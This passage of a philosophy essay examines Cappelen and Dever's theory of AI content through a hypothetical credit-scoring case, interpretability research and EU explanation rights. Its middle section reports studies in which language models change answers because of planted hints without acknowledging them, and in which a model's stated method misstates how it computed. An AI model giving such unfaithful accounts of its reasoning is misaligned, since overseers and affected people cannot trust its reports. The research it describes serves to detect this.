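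The argument for present use is that interpretability researchers usually want to know how a model does, or fails to do, what people now use it for. The view also gives a clear answer about the retrained bank software. As long as the staff use the scores to judge risk, judging risk is one of the software's functions, and a low score for a safe applicant is a mistake. If the scores had come to mean expected profit, the same low score might be correct, and the bank would have misread it. Lucie would surely prefer to be able to say the score was wrong.

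However, people can use one system for several things at once. If a regulator uses the bank's scores to look for signs of discrimination, the software has that function too, and the problem of whose interests count comes back. The mole detector that a perverse programmer relabelled is also a difficult case. If a police force really used it to identify murderers, that would be one of its deployment functions. Its parts would contribute nothing to that use, so they would have no functions to do with murder, but the display as a whole would seem to be a murder verdict that is nearly always wrong. A supporter of the view could reply that a use affects a system's content only if the system is at least somewhat suited to it, which depends on how the system works inside.

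## Whether explaining a decision requires looking inside the system

*Making AI Intelligible* closes by arguing that explaining a neural network's decision should not require knowing its wiring, just as explaining a person's decision does not require knowing how the brain is wired. People justify their decisions to one another every day, and hardly any of them know how their brains work. A loan officer, for example, can usually say why she refused a mortgage without knowing anything about neurons. Cappelen and Dever then find it "exceedingly tempting" to add that knowledge of the wiring is irrelevant to explanation.

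That addition doesn't follow. A doctor can diagnose appendicitis without a scan, but this doesn't make scans irrelevant to the diagnosis. Brains are sometimes relevant to explaining decisions too. After certain strokes, people stop noticing things on their left. A loan officer with this condition might refuse Lucie because the officer never saw the savings listed on the left of the form. The officer would sincerely give other reasons, but a neurologist could explain the refusal better.

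Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from almost the same fact in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) but gives the opposite advice. It points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work, treats this as a limit on what anyone can learn by talking to a model, and concludes, "So we look inside." Cappelen and Dever instead take people's ignorance of their brains to show that explanation doesn't require such knowledge. Who is right depends on what Lucie wants explained and on how accurate stated reasons are.

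### What kind of reason Lucie wants

Cappelen and Dever admit that they still haven't given Lucie a justification. Their theory might show that her score of 550 means she is a poor credit risk, and explain what makes it mean that, but it won't explain why she got 550 and not 720.

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of reason, though the book mentions this only in its footnotes. A normative reason counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone noticed it. Lucie's four missed payments are a normative reason to refuse her. A motivating reason is a consideration the decision-maker acted on, so the missed payments are the loan officer's motivating reason only if she refused Lucie because of them. An explanatory reason is anything that helps explain the decision, including things the officer would never offer in its defence, such as being tired at the end of the day.

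Suppose SmartCredit learned from assessors who marked down people from Lucie's district, and it took 200 points off her score because of her postcode. The bank could go through her file, find missed payments and cite them in the refusal letter. The missed payments would be a good reason to refuse her, but the letter would be wrong about why SmartCredit scored her so low.

We can ask a human officer for her motivating reasons, and we usually accept her answer. SmartCredit can't answer, and it may have no motivating reasons at all. If the bank won't look inside the system, it has to find out what affected the score some other way, for instance by rerunning Lucie's application with a different postcode.

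### How accurate stated reasons are

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Experiments like this show that a sincere and sensible explanation can leave out what made the difference. They don't show that people usually misreport their reasons, because they are designed to find cases where people go wrong.

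Researchers now run a similar test on chatbots that write out their reasoning before answering. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 models with downloadable weights acknowledged hints that changed their answers, using 498 questions and six types of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases and failed to in the other 3,100 or so. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and training and model family predicted it better than size did.

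Such figures depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier study that Young cites found a rate of 39 per cent, while Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59 per cent. They found only 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning, so that training seems to help. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

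A rough keyword count in the same study gave a result that is more worrying for someone in Lucie's position. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers, which are normally all a bank customer would see.

All this is a reason not to trust a system's explanation of its own decisions, but it isn't yet a reason to look inside the system. Nisbett and Wilson changed something and watched what happened, without scanning anyone's brain. The researchers who planted hints did the same without examining the models' internals. But this method depends on someone guessing what to change, so a bank that never thinks of postcodes won't test whether they affect its decisions.

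In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model. This second network has 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing each, and the researchers traced which features influenced which as the network produced an answer. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as predicted.

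When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total at about 92 while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how the model had got the answer, its explanation gave the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

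This could lend some support to Cappelen and Dever. The schoolbook method is a good justification of 95, and anyone who doubts the answer can use it to check without knowing what happened inside the model. But it is a false account of how the model got the answer. This hardly matters for a sum, because the normative reasons settle whether the answer is right. Lucie's case is different because she may have a complaint about how the decision was reached even if the bank can defend the decision itself.

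In a medical example from the same study, the model's stated reason did match what was going on inside it. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features connected with preeclampsia were active inside the model before it had written the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested checking for loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. Nobody could have been confident from the model's words alone that its explanation was accurate. However, Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

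### What it takes to name a feature

The best reply on Dever's side is that these researchers were already relying on externalism, because they label each feature by its connections to things outside it. Nothing in a feature's numbers shows that it is about preeclampsia. Lindsey and colleagues label a feature from the texts that activate it, much as researchers identify a snout detector from pictures. For the arithmetic features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature responded.

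The same goes for the neuron in SmartCredit that passed on 0.37. An engineer might find that its output rises for people who missed payments and call it the missed-payments neuron. That name is correct only because a column in the bank's data records missed payments. The same neuron in the dairy network would have nothing to do with loans. So an engineer who tells Lucie what the neuron represents has already used facts about the bank's records.

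This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to read meaning off the weights alone, but it doesn't show that the inside of the system is irrelevant. We can use facts about the bank's records to work out what the neuron would be about if it mattered. We still have to look inside the network to find out whether the neuron affected Lucie's score.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) tries to accommodate both. He wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". The kind of attitude matters too. For example, he distinguishes a system that believes a certain group is often denied loans from one that has this as a goal.

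His central proposal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In an extension he calls reason logging, the record would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it. In Lucie's case, the log might link "judges that Lucie missed four payments" to "judges that Lucie will probably default". An accurate log would come close to answering her question about which considerations led to her score, and it could also show a link from her postcode.

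Chalmers agrees with Cappelen and Dever that a full description of a system's computation could let us predict what it does without explaining why. He avoids the objection that SmartCredit has no mind by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require one. On this loose standard, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

He has three answers to externalism. Researchers could include facts about the environment when they interpret a system. They could restrict themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states. Or they could use environmental facts where they have them and fairly neutral descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

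The first answer suits SmartCredit best, since the bank knows what its columns record. Narrow content would be of little use to Lucie, because the loan network and the dairy network would share it. With narrow content alone, the bank could tell her only that her score fell because of "whatever the third column measures".

The larger problem is that nobody can yet build such a log. Chalmers reviews the main methods and finds that some need researchers to specify in advance what to look for, while others pick out concepts but rarely whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate and incomplete. SmartCredit may also lack any distinct judgement that Lucie missed four payments, and contain only hundreds of small influences that add up to her score of 550.

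### What European law requires

Cappelen and Dever mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, only briefly in the book. In their later paper on alien content, they write that EU law enshrines a "right to explanation", citing a 2017 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman. Lawyers disputed this at the time. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people therefore had a right only to general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights.

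The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case rather like Lucie's. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would do. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

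The ruling came four years after the book, so Cappelen and Dever didn't make this comparison themselves, but it applies their argument. They would agree with the Court that the bank can't satisfy Lucie by handing over SmartCredit's arithmetic. But the Court also requires the bank to describe the procedure "actually" used, which is a problem for Cappelen and Dever. A justification that the bank puts together afterwards doesn't describe that procedure, however good its reasons are. A theory of what 550 means can help the bank describe the result, but it can't supply the procedure. Still, given the Court's suggestion about different data, the bank may not have to look inside SmartCredit. It could rerun Lucie's application without the missed payments and tell her the new score.

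Article 86 of the EU's AI Act sets a different requirement. It covers decisions that a person or organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's credit. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would matter most to Lucie if a loan officer had made the decision with SmartCredit's help.

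Under the timetable adopted with the Act in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their makers must do. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so the proposal did not change its date. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and would be hard to use while the rules for identifying those systems were delayed.

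Cappelen and Dever's theory is more useful here, because it gives Lucie a way to dispute the bank's account of the score. To explain SmartCredit's role, the bank has to tell her what it took the score to show, and she might reply that the score doesn't show that. If the bank had retrained the software to predict profit, for example, an officer who called the score a measure of creditworthiness would be misdescribing its role. But the decision was based mainly on the bank's own reasons, and Lucie can't learn what those were from a theory of content.

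### If the system's categories have no human equivalent

Both laws assume that someone can put the explanation into words. Cappelen and Dever question this in their paper on alien content, meaning content that an AI system might express but human language can't. They imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and finds a crucial factor that connects some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we couldn't tell what sort of thing we were looking for.

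Cappelen and Dever point out that people who discuss explainable AI mostly assume that outputs have human contents, and that explanation is difficult even then. If SmartCredit refused Lucie because of a category like the one in this example, the bank would have to find a way to relate it to ideas she already has. They offer two suggestions, which they call bridging and integration.

Bridging means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one closely enough to be useful. A description of a painting, for example, captures only some of what the painting shows. An even looser correspondence can be useful. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than reporting it, but a listener who treats it as "I am in pain" can still respond appropriately. Similarly, the bank might tell Lucie that her income looked unstable, if that was the nearest human idea.

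Integration means learning to use the alien content ourselves. An easy way to do this is to invent a word, "gloobish", and define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". But if the bank told Lucie it had refused her for being gloobish in this sense, she would learn only that the system refused her for whatever it refuses people for. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Our deference to the system would fix that meaning without being part of it, much as people can talk about arthritis by relying on what doctors mean by it. They aren't sure this is possible, because deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more, and a credit-scoring network may not be a suitable object of respect.

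Neither method would fit the Court's ruling well. "Unstable income" is intelligible, but it isn't quite the principle that SmartCredit applied, and Lucie could be one of the people for whom the two give different results. "Gloobish" would be accurate, but she wouldn't understand it until she had learned to use it.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund thinks Cappelen and Dever group together three different things. The first is a strange predicate, like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. Such a word may be hard to learn, but it works grammatically and logically like any other predicate. Eklund reserves "alien" for the other two, which differ in structure: languages whose sentences contain no names or predicates of the familiar sorts, and languages that have nothing like sentences that can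 be true or false. He believes such languages are possible, mostly because he has found no good argument against them.

Eklund also doubts Cappelen and Dever's proposal for cases where it is unclear whether something alien counts as content at all. They propose asking what makes a theory of meaning the right one for a given system, then what makes that answer right, and so on through an endless series of levels. Eklund suspects that something has gone wrong if meaning depends on such a series. He suggests that knowledge maximization, which they place one level up, may just be a very general theory of meaning from which more specific ones follow.

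Eklund speculates that AI systems might develop structurally alien languages because they learn through general methods, whereas humans may be born with structures specific to language. But he sees no reason why a system trained on English couldn't use English with its ordinary structure. SmartCredit only sorts applicants, so it seems unlikely to produce anything stranger than grue. The category "a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk non-speculator" is a bit like grue, and Lucie could understand it in a few seconds. She couldn't understand a category with four hundred conditions that quickly, even if they were all about money.
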